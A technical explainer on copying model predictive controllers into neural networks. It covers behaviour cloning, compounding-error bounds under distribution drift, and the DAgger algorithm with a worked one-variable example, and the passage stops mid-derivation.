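# Imitation learning from model predictive control and distribution drift

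## Model predictive control and why it is copied into a neural network

Model predictive control (MPC) controls a system, such as a chemical plant, a vehicle or an insulin pump, by repeatedly planning ahead. At fixed intervals, a computer uses a mathematical model of the system to find the best sequence of actions for the near future. It carries out the first action, then plans again from the system's new state. Engineers like MPC because it can handle several inputs and outputs at once and respect explicit limits, such as a motor's maximum torque. However, the computer must solve an optimisation problem at every interval, which for a long time limited MPC to slow processes such as chemical production.

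One way to avoid solving the optimization problem during operation is to solve it many times in advance, record the answers and train a neural network to reproduce them. The MPC serves as the teacher and the network as the learner. Control engineers call the result approximate MPC.

### One step of the controller

A working MPC usually consists of a state estimator, a model of the system and a solver, according to the review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues, 2023). The state is the list of numbers that sums up the system's present condition, such as its positions and speeds. Sensors often measure only some of these numbers, and the estimator (typically a Kalman filter) infers the rest from noisy readings.

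Starting from that state, the solver considers candidate sequences of actions over a prediction horizon of $N$ steps. The model predicts the states that each sequence would produce, a cost function scores them, and constraints rule out some sequences. The device applies the first action of the best sequence and discards the rest. At the next interval, a new measurement gives the system's actual state, including the effects of disturbances and model errors, and the solver starts again from there.

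The standard case has a linear model and a quadratic cost. In the notation of Ahn, Mhammedi and colleagues (2022), in *Model Predictive Control via On-Policy Imitation Learning*, the problem at state $x$ is

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\left(x_k^\top Q x_k + u_k^\top R u_k\right) + x_N^\top P_f x_N$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0 = x,\quad x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k,\quad x_k\in\mathcal{X},\quad u_k\in\mathcal{U},\quad x_N\in\mathcal{X}_f .$$

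Here $x_k$ is the predicted state $k$ steps ahead and $u_k$ is the action planned for that step. The matrices $A$ and $B$ form the model, which gives the next state from the current state and action. $Q$ sets the penalty for being away from the target, which is zero, and $R$ sets the penalty for effort. $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{U}$ are the sets of permitted states and actions. The terminal cost $P_f$ and terminal set $\mathcal{X}_f$ apply only to the last predicted state. The controller is a policy, meaning a function from states to actions, given by $\pi^\star(x)=u_0^\star(x)$, where $u_0^\star(x)$ is the first action of the optimal plan. The learner has to copy this policy.

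Nonlinear MPC allows any model $x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k)$ and any cost, but its optimization problem is usually slower to solve than the linear one and may have several local optima. The linear problem is convex, so a solver can find its optimum quickly and reliably.

### The feasible set and the terminal conditions

A state can satisfy every constraint and still leave no plan that keeps later states within the constraints. A small system from a lecture by Ghezzi (2025), *Imitation Learning from Nonlinear MPC*, illustrates this. It has two state variables, loosely position $p$ and speed $v$. Each step changes $p$ to $p+v+u$ and $v$ to $v+0.5u$, where $u$ is the action. Both state variables must stay between −5 and 5, and $u$ between −1 and 1. Position 5 and speed 2 are within bounds, but even the hardest braking, $u=-1$, puts the next position at 6, which exceeds the limit.

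The feasible set contains the states from which the MPC can find a plan that meets all its constraints. Ahn and colleagues define it backwards from the end of the horizon, starting with $\mathcal{X}_N=\mathcal{X}_f$. Each earlier set $\mathcal{X}_i$ contains every state in $\mathcal{X}$ from which some action in $\mathcal{U}$ leads into $\mathcal{X}_{i+1}$. After $N$ steps, $\mathcal{X}_0$ is the feasible set.

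Starting inside this set does not guarantee that the system stays there. Suppose the controller for Ghezzi's system looked only one step ahead and had no terminal set. At position 4 and speed 2, it would brake fully and reach position 5 at speed 1.5, which the constraints allow. From there, even full braking takes the system to position 5.5, which is past the position limit, so the controller has no allowed action left even though it obeyed its constraints at every earlier step.

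Terminal conditions are meant to prevent this. The designer chooses $\mathcal{X}_f$ to be control invariant, meaning that from any state in it, some permitted action keeps the next state in it. If the model is exact, a feasible plan at one step then guarantees a feasible plan at the next, because the controller can drop the action already taken and append one that keeps the state inside $\mathcal{X}_f$. Control theorists call this property persistent or recursive feasibility. The terminal cost helps ensure stability by accounting for what happens after the horizon ends.

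### Why engineers copy the controller

The most obvious reason to copy MPC into a neural network is the time MPC takes to solve its optimization problem. *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation of Nonlinear Time-Optimal Model* (De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues, 2026) studies a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings from the end of a rotating arm. The MPC plans 60 steps ahead to swing the rod upright in minimum time. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025) is about controlling a power tool that strikes up to 40 times a second and needs a new torque command every millisecond.

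| System | Interval between actions | Exact MPC, mean / worst | Network, mean / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furuta pendulum (De Baecke and colleagues) | 30 ms in the MPC's model | 114 / 733 ms | 0.41 / 1.0 ms |
| Impact wrench (Benazet and colleagues) | 1 ms | 116 / 326 ms | 0.24 / 1.64 ms |

The worst-case computation time matters more than the mean, because a single late action may be enough to lose control of the system. An iterative solver's computation time varies widely from state to state, whereas a network performs the same arithmetic every time. Even so, the wrench network's slowest run missed its deadline. Its timings were measured on a desktop processor. The pendulum network needed a laptop's graphics chip to reach 1,000 actions a second, compared with about 95 on the main processor.

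The problem is worse on small devices. *Lightweight Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous Attitude Synchronization* (2026) reports runtimes on a microcontroller about 40 times those on a laptop processor. One solver could plan 30 steps ahead on the microcontroller, but another ran out of memory after 15.

Copying MPC into a neural network is not always necessary. *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC using an Active-Set Method on Nano-Quadcopters* (2026) describes an exact linear MPC running on the microcontroller of a palm-sized drone, with a solver whose timing the designers could certify before flight. *NMPCM* (2025) similarly reports that linear MPC now runs on such chips, while nonlinear MPC still faces a significant barrier. For a modest linear problem, an engineer should probably try a good solver first. The case for a network is much stronger when the model is nonlinear,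 the horizon is long, or the MPC must plan for many possible disturbances at once.

State estimation also takes computing time. The wrench has sensors for the angles of the motor and the hammer, but its controller needs the hammer's speed as well, which a Kalman filter has to infer. The filter and the controller must both run on one processor within the same millisecond, so the solver has less than a millisecond. The network replaces only the solver, so the filter still has to run. The network receives the same estimated state the MPC would have received, including its errors.

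A well-designed MPC guarantees constraint satisfaction, stability and recursive feasibility. Gonzalez Arango and colleagues point out that a network trained to imitate it loses these guarantees unless the designer takes specific steps to keep them.

### Explicit MPC, the exact alternative

Explicit MPC also moves the solving offline, and it keeps the controller exact. With a linear model, a quadratic cost and linear constraints, the feasible set splits into flat-sided regions, and inside region $i$ the policy $\pi^\star$ is an affine function of the state, $K_i x + g_i$. Roughly, each region contains the states for which the same constraints bind at the optimum. Once those constraints are known, the remaining problem has a closed-form solution. Explicit MPC computes all the regions beforehand and stores them. In operation, the device only finds the region containing the current state and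 applies that region's formula.

However, the number of regions can grow exponentially with the horizon and the number of constraints. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, give an example with two masses on springs, four state variables and a horizon of only seven steps. The exact policy has 2,317 regions and takes 692 kB to store, while the cheap microcontroller on which they later ran their networks has 32 kB of working memory.

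Their alternative rests on a neat correspondence. A ReLU network alternates affine maps with the operation $\max(0,\cdot)$, so the function it computes is itself piecewise affine. Karg and Lucia prove that such networks can represent any explicit MPC policy of this kind exactly, after a suitable rescaling of states and actions. The argument has three steps:

1. Any piecewise affine function with a single output is the difference of two convex piecewise affine functions.
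2. A convex one is simply the maximum of its affine pieces.
3. A ReLU network whose width is the number of state variables plus one, and whose depth is the number of pieces, can compute that maximum exactly.

Two networks per control input therefore suffice.

The depth in the theorem grows with the number of pieces, so an exact copy may need a very deep network. The proof also shows only that the right weights exist, not that training will find them. The practical gain comes from approximating the controller. The number of regions a deep network can represent grows exponentially with its number of layers, while its storage grows only linearly. In 10,000 simulated runs of the two masses, a network with six layers of six neurons (247 stored numbers, 1.93 kB) took on average 1.5% longer than the exact controller to bring the system to rest. A network of similar size with a single hidden layer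 took 12.5% longer. On the microcontroller, the deep network needed 1.6 ms to compute each action.

In nonlinear MPC, the policy is no longer piecewise affine, so any explicit version has to be an approximation. Parisini and Zoppoli proposed a neural network approximation as early as 1995.

### Behaviour cloning, and what kind of teacher an MPC is

The simplest way to train the learner is behaviour cloning. The teacher controls the system from $m$ different starting states for $T$ steps each, where $T$ is the task horizon: the number of steps the learner will have to run, as opposed to the $N$ steps the MPC plans ahead. Each run $i$ gives states $x_t^{(i)}$ together with the teacher's actions in them. Training then looks for network weights $\theta$ that minimise the average squared difference between the learner's and the teacher's actions:

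$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{mT}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left\|\pi_\theta\big(x_t^{(i)}\big)-\pi^\star\big(x_t^{(i)}\big)\right\|^2 .$$

This is ordinary supervised learning. Every state in the sum comes from the teacher's runs, so a low loss is weak evidence that the learner will match the teacher in states it reaches through its own small mistakes (the problem of distribution drift).

Most thinking about imitation learning assumed a human teacher, such as a driver or a surgeon. A human can demonstrate the task and comment afterwards, but a driver can't easily give the exact steering angle for a skid that never happened. Ahn and colleagues note that getting an MPC's action in any desired state only requires solving one more optimisation problem. The state must be feasible, because otherwise there is no plan to copy.

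An MPC is also more consistent than a human demonstrator, because the same solver returns the same action when given the same state and initial guess. In a nonlinear problem, however, different initial guesses can lead the solver to different local optima and so produce conflicting labels for nearly identical states.

A model predictive controller's objective is also known, and Ghezzi shows how to use it to evaluate a learner's proposed action. One can fix the first action at the proposed one, let the solver optimise the rest of the plan, and check the resulting objective value. A human expert's objective is generally unknown, so the learner can only measure how far its action is from the demonstrated one.

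Querying an MPC teacher takes computing time. Benazet and colleagues trained the wrench network on 1.5 million solved problems, more than any human would answer. At their average of 116 ms per solution, that takes about 48 hours on one processor, which is feasible and easy to split across machines. Computing time is a bigger constraint on harder problems. For the pendulum, De Baecke and colleagues found that the slow solver limited the supply of training data as well as the use of the MPC in operation, so it matters which states are queried.

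### Where approximate MPC stands

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that combines machine learning and control, and treats approximate MPC as a branch of imitation learning in which the expert is a machine. It gives fast evaluation and constant runtime as the core motivations for approximate MPC. The guarantee it lists is constraint satisfaction despite copying errors, which designers obtain by building in safety margins or by projecting the network's output back onto permitted actions. For model-free reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error, it lists the guarantees as "none intrinsic". Its open questions include how to adapt a finished network when the system's parameters change, and how to copy an MPC that has several equally good answers.

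They also observe that, despite all the theory, there are "only a few applications in hardware", among them power electronics, robots and a production-grade control unit for cars. The wrench is one of the newer cases, and the evidence from it is limited. In Benazet and colleagues' hardware test, the network ran the tool for one second under moderate load and held the hammer much steadier than the conventional controller had. But the load was too light for either controller to break the safety limit, so the test gives little evidence of whether the network would respect that limit under a heavier load. The angle at impact also settled near 0.16 radians instead of the intended 0.2. Benazet and colleagues think a mismatch between the simulated tool and the real one is the likely cause, in which case even a perfect copy of the MPC would have had the same error.

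## How small copying errors carry the system away from the training data

The states a system visits depend on both the controller and the system itself. A learner's training data usually come from the exact MPC running on a simulator. In operation, the network replaces the MPC and the real machine replaces the simulator. Either change can take the system to states that are not in the data, and the two changes need different fixes.

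Distribution drift comes from the network's own errors. A slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next action may be worse. Plant mismatch, a difference between the model used in training and the real system (the plant), can also shift the states visited, even if the network copies the MPC perfectly. The impact wrench of Benazet and colleagues probably settled at the wrong angle because of plant mismatch.

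An engineer can tell drift from model mismatch by running the learner in the simulator that produced its training data. The plant is unchanged there, so any departure from the teacher's trajectories is drift. If the exact MPC shows the same fault on the real plant (or on a simulator with altered parameters, if it is too slow for the real plant), the cause is mismatch. More labels from the teacher help against drift but do little against mismatch, because the MPC computes every label with the same wrong model.

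Mismatch between the plant a controller was designed for and the plant it runs on can destabilise the system. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) construct two plants and two controllers, where each controller stabilises its own plant and destabilises the other. Even a perfect copy of one controller would therefore fail on the other plant. Mismatch and copying errors also make each other worse, since mismatch pushes the system into unfamiliar states, where the network copies the controller least accurately.

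### A learner with zero training loss that loses control

Drift needs very little to get going. Consider a plant with one state variable $y$ and one action $v$:

$$y(t+1)=1.2\,y(t)+v(t).$$

Without control, $y$ grows by 20% per step. The teacher applies $v=-0.7y$, which gives $y(t+1)=0.5\,y(t)$. If every demonstration starts at the target, $y=0$, with no disturbance, the state and action stay at zero, so the training set contains only the pair (0, 0), however many runs the engineer records. A learner of the form $v=ky$ fits this data perfectly for every gain $k$. But it keeps the plant stable only if $k$ lies between −2.2 and −0.2, and the data provide no basis for choosing a gain in that range.

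The learner with $k=0$ always outputs zero, so a disturbance of 0.01 grows to $0.01\times1.2^{30}$, or about 2.4, after 30 steps, whereas the teacher would have halved it at every step. If the actuator can only deliver actions between −1 and 1, the strongest correction at $y=5$ only keeps the state constant, and above 5 the state grows whatever the controller does. With this learner, the state passes 5 after 35 steps, and even the teacher could not then bring it back down.

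The initial push can also come from the learner. Suppose one policy always outputs 0.01 and another outputs $-0.7y+0.01$. Both miss the correct action by 0.01 on the demonstrations, so they have the same training loss. Starting from $y=0$, the first policy drives the system to $y=11.8$ after 30 steps, while under the second the system settles at $y=0.02$. The training loss measures the size of the error at $y=0$, but the later drift depends on how the policy's output changes as $y$ moves away from zero, and the data contain no information about that.

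Real demonstrations cover more than one state, but a good controller keeps the system in a narrow band around its target, so the same gap appears in milder form. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes it in a video game, where a linear model learned to steer a car from screen images and a person's steering. A linear model was adequate for the task, and its error on held-out images was close to its training error. It still failed three or four times per lap, and no amount of extra demonstration data fixed this. The model's small errors took the car near the edge of the road, where people rarely drive, so the training data included few images from there.

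### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the extra cost of such errors can grow with the square of the task horizon $T$. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result as follows. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of running policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the teacher's in a state drawn at random from the teacher's runs. Then

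$$J(\pi_\theta)\le J(\pi^\star)+T^2\varepsilon .$$

The proof is short:

1. Start the teacher and the learner in the same state and expose them to the same random disturbances. As long as they choose the same actions, their runs coincide, so the learner sees only states from the teacher's distribution.
2. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability of disagreement at step $t$ of the teacher's run. These probabilities average $\varepsilon$, so the chance of at least one disagreement in the whole run is at most their sum, $T\varepsilon$.
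3. A run without disagreement costs the same as the teacher's. A run with one costs at most $T$ more. Multiplying the two gives $T^2\varepsilon$.

With $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound allows 10 units of extra cost, out of a possible 100. Some systems reach this bound. Suppose the learner errs only at the first step, in 10% of runs, so its error rate averaged over the 100 steps is 0.001. If that error traps the system in a state with a cost of 1 per step, the expected extra cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10.

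Errors spread evenly over the run do about half as much damage. Ross and colleagues cite Kääriäinen's formula for the expected number of mistakes in a sequence-prediction problem. The formula fits, for example, a predictor that should keep repeating a symbol but flips it with probability 0.001 at each step. If the predictor receives the correct previous symbol each time, it makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps. If it uses its own last output instead, an error persists until the next flip, and the average rises to 4.7.

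The total extra cost can never exceed $T$, so the bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ reaches $1/T$. The wrench's controller acts 1,000 times a second, so even for one second of operation, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.001. Bagnell suggests treating $T$ as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can propagate, rather than as the number of decisions. In the one-variable example, the teacher shrinks any deviation to under 1% of its original size within seven steps, while under the learner that outputs zero, the deviation never fades.

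### Recoverability

Ross and colleagues prove a second bound that makes this idea exact. It measures $\varepsilon$ in the states the learner itself visits. It also uses a number $u$ (unrelated to the action $u_t$), which is the most that a single wrong action in one of those states can add to the total cost if the teacher acts from then on. A small $u$ means that mistakes are recoverable. The bound is

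$$J(\pi_\theta)\le J(\pi^\star)+uT\varepsilon .$$

The proof passes from teacher to learner one step at a time. Let $\pi_{1:t}$ be the hybrid policy in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the teacher for the rest. Then $\pi_{1:0}$ is the teacher, $\pi_{1:T}$ is the learner, and

$$J(\pi_\theta)-J(\pi^\star)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi_{1:t})-J(\pi_{1:t-1})\big].$$

Two neighbouring hybrids both follow the learner before step $t$, so they reach that step in a state from the learner's own distribution. One then takes the learner's action and the other takes the teacher's, and both follow the teacher afterwards. Their costs therefore differ by at most $u$ times the probability that the two actions differ. Summing over the $T$ steps gives a bound of $uT\varepsilon$.

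For $T=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the bound is $0.1u$. In the worst case $u$ is about $T$, which makes the bound 10 again. It is much smaller if the teacher can quickly bring the system back to where it would otherwise have been. In the one-variable example, let the loss at each step be $|y|$, capped at 1. An action that is wrong by $e$ shifts the following states by $e$, $e/2$, $e/4$ and so on, which adds at most $2e$ to the total loss. If no action is wrong by more than 1, $u$ is at most 2 and the bound is 0.2. With the actuator limit, however, one bad action near $y=5$ can cause a loss that lasts for the rest of the run, so $u$ there is of order $T$.

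The second bound is not simply a sharper version of the first, because the first measures $\varepsilon$ on the demonstrations and the second measures it on the learner's own states. The learner that always outputs zero has $\varepsilon=0$ on the demonstrations. Once a disturbance has moved the state, it disagrees with the teacher at every step, so its $\varepsilon$ on its own states is close to 1. A small $u$ helps only if the learner's error on its own states is reduced, which requires labels for those states. The algorithm DAgger supplies them.

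### Continuous actions and incremental stability

Both bounds treat an action as either right or wrong, which suits a choice between left and right but not a continuous action such as a motor torque. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can estimate a function with slope at most 1 from $n$ noise-free samples to within an error of about $1/n$, yet have zero probability of being exactly right at a new point. Then $\varepsilon=1$ however accurate the copy is, and the quadratic bound allows an extra cost of $T^2$, even though the extra cost cannot exceed $T$.

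For continuous actions, the useful quantity is how far an action is from the teacher's, and the effect of that distance depends on the plant. Control theorists describe it through incremental stability. Take two runs of the same system, with states $x_t$ and $x_t'$ and inputs $u_t$ and $u_t'$. The system is exponentially incrementally stable if there are constants $C\ge1$ and $0<\rho<1$ such that, for all starting states and inputs,

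$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\|\le C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\|+\sum_{k=1}^{t}C\rho^{\,t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\| .$$

The first term covers the difference in starting states and the second the differences in inputs. The effects of both decay exponentially. A plant may have this property on its own (open-loop stability) or together with a controller (closed-loop stability). In the closed-loop case, the inputs are disturbances added to the controller's actions. The plant in the one-variable example lacks this property on its own but has it under the teacher's control, with $C=1$ and $\rho=0.5$. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) treats incremental stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability.

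A learner can make the system unstable even when its teacher keeps it stable. Zhang and colleagues point out that the learner's errors act as disturbances to the teacher's closed loop, and that these disturbances can grow. The learner that outputs zero differs from the teacher by $0.7y$. Adding this to the teacher's $0.5y$ gives $1.2y$, which is the unstable plant without control.

Stability of the learner's own closed loop is enough. Suppose that loop satisfies the inequality above, that the learner's action changes by at most $L$ times any change in the state, and that the cost per step changes no faster than the state and action do. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most

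$$\frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2+L)$$

times the total action error on the teacher's states. For a learner with the teacher's gain in the example, the factor is 5.4, however long the task. The total error adds up over the steps, so the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$, with no compounding beyond that.

### Exponential error on a stable plant

The teacher's data may not show whether the learner's loop is stable. Simchowitz and colleagues formalize this in a theorem about what they call simple policies. A simple policy has no memory, its average action is a smooth function of the state, and any randomness it adds has the same distribution in every state. An ordinary network with smooth activations, trained on squared error, is a typical case.

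They construct a family of problems in which the plants are stable with and without their teachers, and the teachers are smooth and deterministic. From $n$ demonstrations, some method can learn a simple policy whose error on the teacher's states is only about $\varepsilon_n$, a quantity that shrinks as $n$ grows. Yet for any method that returns simple policies, at least one problem in the family produces an extra cost of at least a constant times

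$$\min\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\;1/(ML^2)\},$$

where $L$ and $M$ limit the slope and curvature of the learned policy. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 at $T=100$ and about 17,000 at $T=200$. The theorem restricts only the form of the finished policy, so a cleverer training method does not help. It applies equally to behaviour cloning and to reinforcement learning from recorded data.

The core of the proof is a pair of plants that look identical in the demonstrations. Each follows $x_{t+1}=A_ix_t+u_t$ with teacher $u_t=K_ix_t$. For one choice of the free parameter in the construction, the matrices are

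$$A_1=\begin{bmatrix}1.4&0.6\\-0.6&0.2\end{bmatrix},\quad K_1=\begin{bmatrix}-1.4&-0.6\\0.6&0\end{bmatrix},\quad A_2=\begin{bmatrix}-0.9&0.6\\0&0.2\end{bmatrix},\quad K_2=\begin{bmatrix}0.9&-0.6\\0&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

Both plants are stable without control, and each is also stable when controlled by its own teacher. Suppose the demonstrations start in states whose first coordinate is zero. In a state $(0,z)$, both teachers choose the action $(-0.6z,0)$, and both plants move to $(0,0.2z)$. The first coordinate stays at zero for the whole run, so the learner can't distinguish the plants from the demonstrations.

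A linear learner that copies these actions must have a gain matrix whose second column is $(-0.6,0)$. It is free to choose the first column. Call the top entry of that column $a$. If an error then appears in the first coordinate, plant 1 multiplies it by $1.4+a$ at each step and plant 2 by $a-0.9$. Plant 1 is stable only for $a$ between −2.4 and −0.4, and plant 2 only for $a$ between −0.1 and 1.9. The ranges don't overlap. At the best compromise, $a=-0.25$, the error grows by 15% per step in either plant. Doing nothing would keep both plants stable, but then the learner would no longer be copying the teacher. (The same matrices show the danger of plant mismatch: swap the teachers and the error grows 2.3-fold at each step.)

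With enough data, the learner could copy a purely linear teacher exactly and never make a first error. To cause one, Simchowitz and colleagues add a second region of the state space, where the teacher follows a complicated nonlinear function that $n$ demonstrations determine only to within about $\varepsilon_n$. The teacher's action there sends the system exactly to zero, but the learner's action leaves a small error along the first coordinate, a direction in which no demonstration shows the right response.

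They also trained networks on a stable plant of this kind. As training went on, the loss on held-out demonstrations fell while the deviation in actual runs rose, so the lowest validation loss would have been a poor basis for choosing a network. Over long runs, random actions kept the system closer to the correct path than the learned policies did, because the plant's stability damped their effects.

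Policies that are not simple can sometimes avoid this drift. Committing to several actions at once (action chunking) lets a stable plant damp an error before the learner reacts to it. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, find that robot policies that act on a delayed observation often get much of the same benefit.

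### Unstable plants

Simchowitz and colleagues prove a stronger result for plants that are unstable on their own. Even if the teacher stabilises the plant, the worst-case extra cost is at least a constant times $\min\{2^T\varepsilon_n,1\}$. At that rate, an error of 0.001 reaches full size in about ten steps. The bound covers every method that learns only from the teacher's runs, including those with random, non-smooth or history-dependent policies.

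On a stable plant, a learner that has not learned the right correction can apply little control and let the error die out. An unstable plant amplifies the error, so the learner must immediately apply the right correction, in a direction the demonstrations never showed.

Memory can help when the learner has few possibilities to distinguish. For a plant $x_{t+1}=\xi r x_t+u_t$, where $r>1$ is known and only the sign $\xi$ is unknown, the learner can infer the sign from one observed step and then cancel the error. With many state variables, roughly speaking, the learner has too many possible directions to test before the error has grown large.

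The theorem applies only to fairly large systems, because the number of steps $T$ can be at most $\tfrac12e^{d/8}$, where $d$ is the number of state variables. Even ten steps require at least 24 variables. The Furuta pendulum is unstable when upright, but it has only four state variables (two angles and two speeds), so the theorem does not rule out cloning its controller from recorded runs.

### When the data are spread out, or the dynamics known

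Behaviour cloning works if the teacher's states are sufficiently spread out. Simchowitz and colleagues require the states at each step after the first to have a probability density that varies gradually over a convex region, with little probability near the region's edge. The teacher and learner must both be smooth, and the teacher must make the closed loop incrementally stable, though the plant may be unstable on its own. Once the learner's error on the demonstrations is below a threshold, its extra cost is at most proportional to $T$ times that error, plus a term for the probability near the edge.

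Spread in the training data helps because it reveals the slope of the teacher's policy. If a smooth learner is close to a smooth teacher throughout a small region, its response to small deviations must also be about right. In the one-variable example, suppose the demonstrations start anywhere between −1 and 1 with equal probability. The learner that outputs zero had no error before, but now has a mean squared error of 0.16 on the first step alone. Training would push its gain towards −0.7. A precise MPC doesn't produce such data by itself, because it removes deviations quickly, but engineers can create the spread by adding noise while the teacher acts.

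All of the lower bounds also assume that the learner does not know the dynamics. Someone who knew that plant 1 was the true one would choose $a=-1.4$. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner that knew the dynamics could avoid compounding errors by searching only among policies that stabilise the plant, though the search might take a lot of computation. An MPC designer already has a model of the dynamics, because the teacher plans with one. The designer can run the learner on this model, see which states it drifts into, and solve the MPC problem there. The exponential bounds apply to a designer who trains the learner on recorded trajectories without using the model.

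The model helps only as far as it is accurate. If it does not determine whether the real machine behaves like plant 1 or plant 2, a learner that is stable in simulation may be unstable on the real machine.

### A milder result with log loss

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about cloning. Their learner assigns a probability to each action, and training minimises the log loss, the sum of $\log\big(1/\pi(a\mid x)\big)$ over the demonstrated states $x$ and actions $a$. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the learner can represent, and suppose it contains the teacher. For a deterministic teacher and $n$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

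$$J(\pi_\theta)-J(\pi^\star)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest total cost a run can have. If each step costs up to 1, then $R=T$ and the bound grows linearly with the horizon. If the total cost has a fixed limit, the horizon drops out entirely.

The improvement comes from the second step of the quadratic proof, which added up $T$ separate chances of disagreement. Minimising the log loss maximises the likelihood of whole trajectories, which limits the chance of *any* disagreement during a run to the order of $\log|\Pi|/n$, with no factor of $T$. The quadratic bound still holds for someone who knows only the average error $\varepsilon$, but log loss provides more information than that average.

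The linear growth also depends on using one policy, or at least shared parameters, for all time steps, as networks that copy an MPC normally do. Foster and colleagues prove that under these conditions no method can beat order $T/n$ on every problem, even if it can query the teacher and mistakes are easy to recover from. So when the learner can represent the teacher and actions are discrete, a long horizon alone is not a reason to prefer queries over recorded demonstrations.

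In one of their experiments, a simulated two-legged figure walks using six continuous actions. The learner's shortfall did not grow with the horizon. This is good evidence that exponential growth is far from universal, although the test favoured the learner, which had the same network architecture as the teacher and so could represent it exactly.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a deterministic teacher with continuous actions. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) explains that when a learner spreads its probability smoothly over a continuous range, it gives zero probability to any exact value, including the teacher's action. The chance of disagreement is therefore 1, and the theorem guarantees only the trivial bound that the extra cost is at most $T$.

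Rounding the actions to a finite grid restores a positive probability of agreement, but the rounding errors then affect the plant. Cao and Xie prove that their effect grows only polynomially with $T$ if the plant is incrementally stable on its own and the learner's distribution over actions changes gradually with the state. A deterministic policy generally fails the second condition, because even a tiny change in its action moves all the probability to a new value. A looser version of the condition can hold on a uniform grid if the teacher's actions don't change too steeply. Gaussian noise also satisfies the condition, but the noise is itself an action error, so the guarantee can't approach zero while the noise remains, which is how the result can be consistent with the exponential lower bounds.

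The assumption that the learner can represent the teacher is also doubtful for small controllers. Karg and Lucia's small network, for example, only approximates the exact policy. Foster and colleagues show that if the best available policy still disagrees with the teacher at a fixed rate on the teacher's states, the guarantee for cloning that simply counts wrong actions can again contain a term quadratic in $T$, which more demonstrations do not remove. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that such a learner has to make some mistakes and needs to interact with the system to find out which of them compound.

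## DAgger: letting the learner act and asking the controller for the right action

A learner that clones a controller fails in states its training data do not cover. Engineers can't easily list those states in advance because they depend on the learner's own mistakes. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, finds them by running the learner. The teacher labels each state the learner reached with the action the teacher would have taken there, and the learner trains again on the old and new data together.

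### The algorithm line by line

1. Start with an empty dataset $\mathcal D$ and any initial learner $\hat\pi_1$.
2. In round $i$, form a mixed policy $\pi_i$. At each step, the teacher acts with probability $\beta_i$ and the learner $\hat\pi_i$ acts otherwise.
3. Run $\pi_i$ for $T$ steps, from one or more starting states, and record the states it visits.
4. Query the teacher in each of those states, which gives pairs $(x,\pi^\star(x))$.
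5. Add the pairs to $\mathcal D$.
6. Train the next learner, $\hat\pi_{i+1}$, on all of $\mathcal D$.
7. After $N$ rounds, return the learner that performs best on validation.

The learner influences which states enter the data, but the teacher provides every label, even for steps where the learner acted.

The first round usually has $\beta_1=1$, so the teacher chooses every action and the round is ordinary behaviour cloning. In the simplest schedule, the learner acts alone from the second round on. The alternative is to phase the teacher out gradually, for example with $\beta_i=p^{\,i-1}$ for some $p$ below 1. This helps when the first learners are so poor that they spend their runs in states a better learner would never visit. The theory requires only that the average of the $\beta_i$ tends to zero.

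The last step has to validate each candidate on its own runs, not on held-out demonstrations. The last learner is not always the best, because each round can change which states the next learner reaches.

Espin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep-MPC*, applied the algorithm to charging a simulated lithium-ion battery. Their MPC chooses a charging current every 10 seconds, subject to limits on voltage and temperature. They began with 500 charging episodes of 200 steps each, then ran 15 rounds of 100 episodes, halving $\beta$ each time, for a final dataset of 2,000 episodes. In round 5, the teacher acts at only one step in 32, but nearly every 200-step run contains at least one of its actions. It takes until about round 12 for the learner to act alone in roughly 19 runs out of 20.

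### One round on the scalar example

The plant $y(t+1)=1.2\,y(t)+v(t)$ from the previous section shows what the new labels add. The teacher applies $v=-0.7y$, the demonstrations contain only the pair (0, 0), and the learner $v=ky$ has ended up with $k=0$. Suppose a disturbance moves the state to 0.01 while the learner is acting.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State $y$ | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0144 | 0.01728 |
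| Learner's action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher's label | −0.007 | −0.0084 | −0.01008 | −0.0121 |

Every new pair lies on the line $v=-0.7y$. The least-squares gain is

$$k=\frac{\sum y\,v}{\sum y^2}=-0.7,$$

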